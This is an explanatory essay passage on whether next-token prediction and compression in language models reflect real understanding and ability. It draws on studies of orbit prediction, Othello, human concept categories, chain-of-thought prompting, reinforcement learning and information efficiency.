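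Rounding is one possible cause of the poor results. A coder that stores probabilities as whole numbers out of 65,536 has to give every token at least 1, or it could not encode that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these minimums take up 76% of the total. A token that the model predicts with near certainty then gets a probability of 0.24 and takes 2 bits to encode instead of almost none. Storing probabilities out of 16.8 million reduces the waste to 0.3%. With that change and some simple predictors added, a model of only 135 million parameters compressed a document published after its training to 0.72 bits per byte. The poor results in other languages probably have a different cause, since a model trained mostly on English predicts other languages badly.

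### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Sutskever had argued that a network can predict text very well only by learning something about the process that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using a process that is known exactly. They trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position in simulated solar systems that follow Newton's laws. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

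They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A network that had already learned the law would need only a few examples. But the network's forces were inaccurate, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical formulas that differed for each set of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear.

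The network may have needed to learn little about forces to reduce its loss. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very precisely using ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. A planet's mass also affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so a network can ignore mass when predicting positions. These facts don't fully explain the network's failure, because the way force changes with distance shapes every orbit in the data.

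Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the test on the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same position. They repeatedly trained a network on a few positions with made-up labels and looked at how it labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to games that reach different ones. The networks instead tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all they had needed to predict the next move.

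These were small networks trained on one narrow kind of data, so the results provide little direct evidence about a model that has read physics textbooks, which can state Newton's law because people wrote it down. But the experiment is good evidence against inferring from accurate prediction that a model knows the underlying process. Solomonoff's predictor would favour Newton's law if it gave the shortest program for the orbits, whereas training a real network may produce only rules of thumb that predict almost as well.

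### Compression and human concepts

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer, LeCun and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models group things as people do. They used three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories. People consider a robin a very typical bird, for example, and a bat a poor example.

Shani and colleagues sorted these words into clusters using the lists of numbers that represent them in more than 40 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the clusters from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Within a category, however, the models' numbers barely reflected people's judgments of how typical each item was.

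Shani and colleagues then scored each grouping by the bits needed to identify an item, plus a penalty for putting unlike items together. The models' groupings were more efficient by this score than the human ones. The researchers suggest that human concepts look wasteful because they keep details that are useful in other situations.

This is lossy compression of a model's internal numbers, so it does not contradict Mahoney or Hutter, who meant compression that restores a text exactly. A model might also rank birds sensibly if asked, whatever its internal distances. More relevant is that the large next-word predictors were no closer to human categories than a much smaller model. Better prediction does not have to make a machine's concepts more human, even if it makes the machine more capable.

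### Greater ability at the same loss

In 2022 Google researchers gave school arithmetic problems to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. It solved 18% of them when the examples in the prompt showed only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the steps. Both prompts used the same network, so its loss on any given text did not change. Bits per character alone therefore cannot determine a model's ability, which also depends on how people use it.

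Reinforcement learning widened this gap. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised its base model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers rarely publish a model's loss on ordinary text before and after such training, so it is unclear how much the loss changes. It may well rise, for the reason that led Huang and colleagues to exclude fine-tuned models.

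In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and predicted text far better. GPT-3 still had much more knowledge, but it often did not do what the user asked.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, come closest to testing whether compression still tracks ability after this later training. They estimated how much information a model's internal numbers contain about the tokens it has read, and how much about the tokens that follow. They call a model efficient if most of the information it keeps helps with prediction. Across 47 open models, efficiency had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation with those scores was 0.76 for a second measure, how well the internal numbers separated answers people preferred from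 answers they rejected. In the two model families they checked, later training increased this separation and hardly changed how much information the models kept about their input.

Conklin and colleagues also found that efficient compression of web text predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions, which correlated with the information about preferences. They did not measure bits per character, so nobody has yet repeated Huang's comparison on models after reinforcement learning.

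Pretraining still seems to determine how much later training can achieve. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2023 study of Meta's LLaMA models gave early evidence that base models that predicted better were also better at mathematics after fine-tuning. If that holds generally, developers were right to work on prediction first, even though a model's final ability also depends on later training, whose effects the pretraining loss does not measure.
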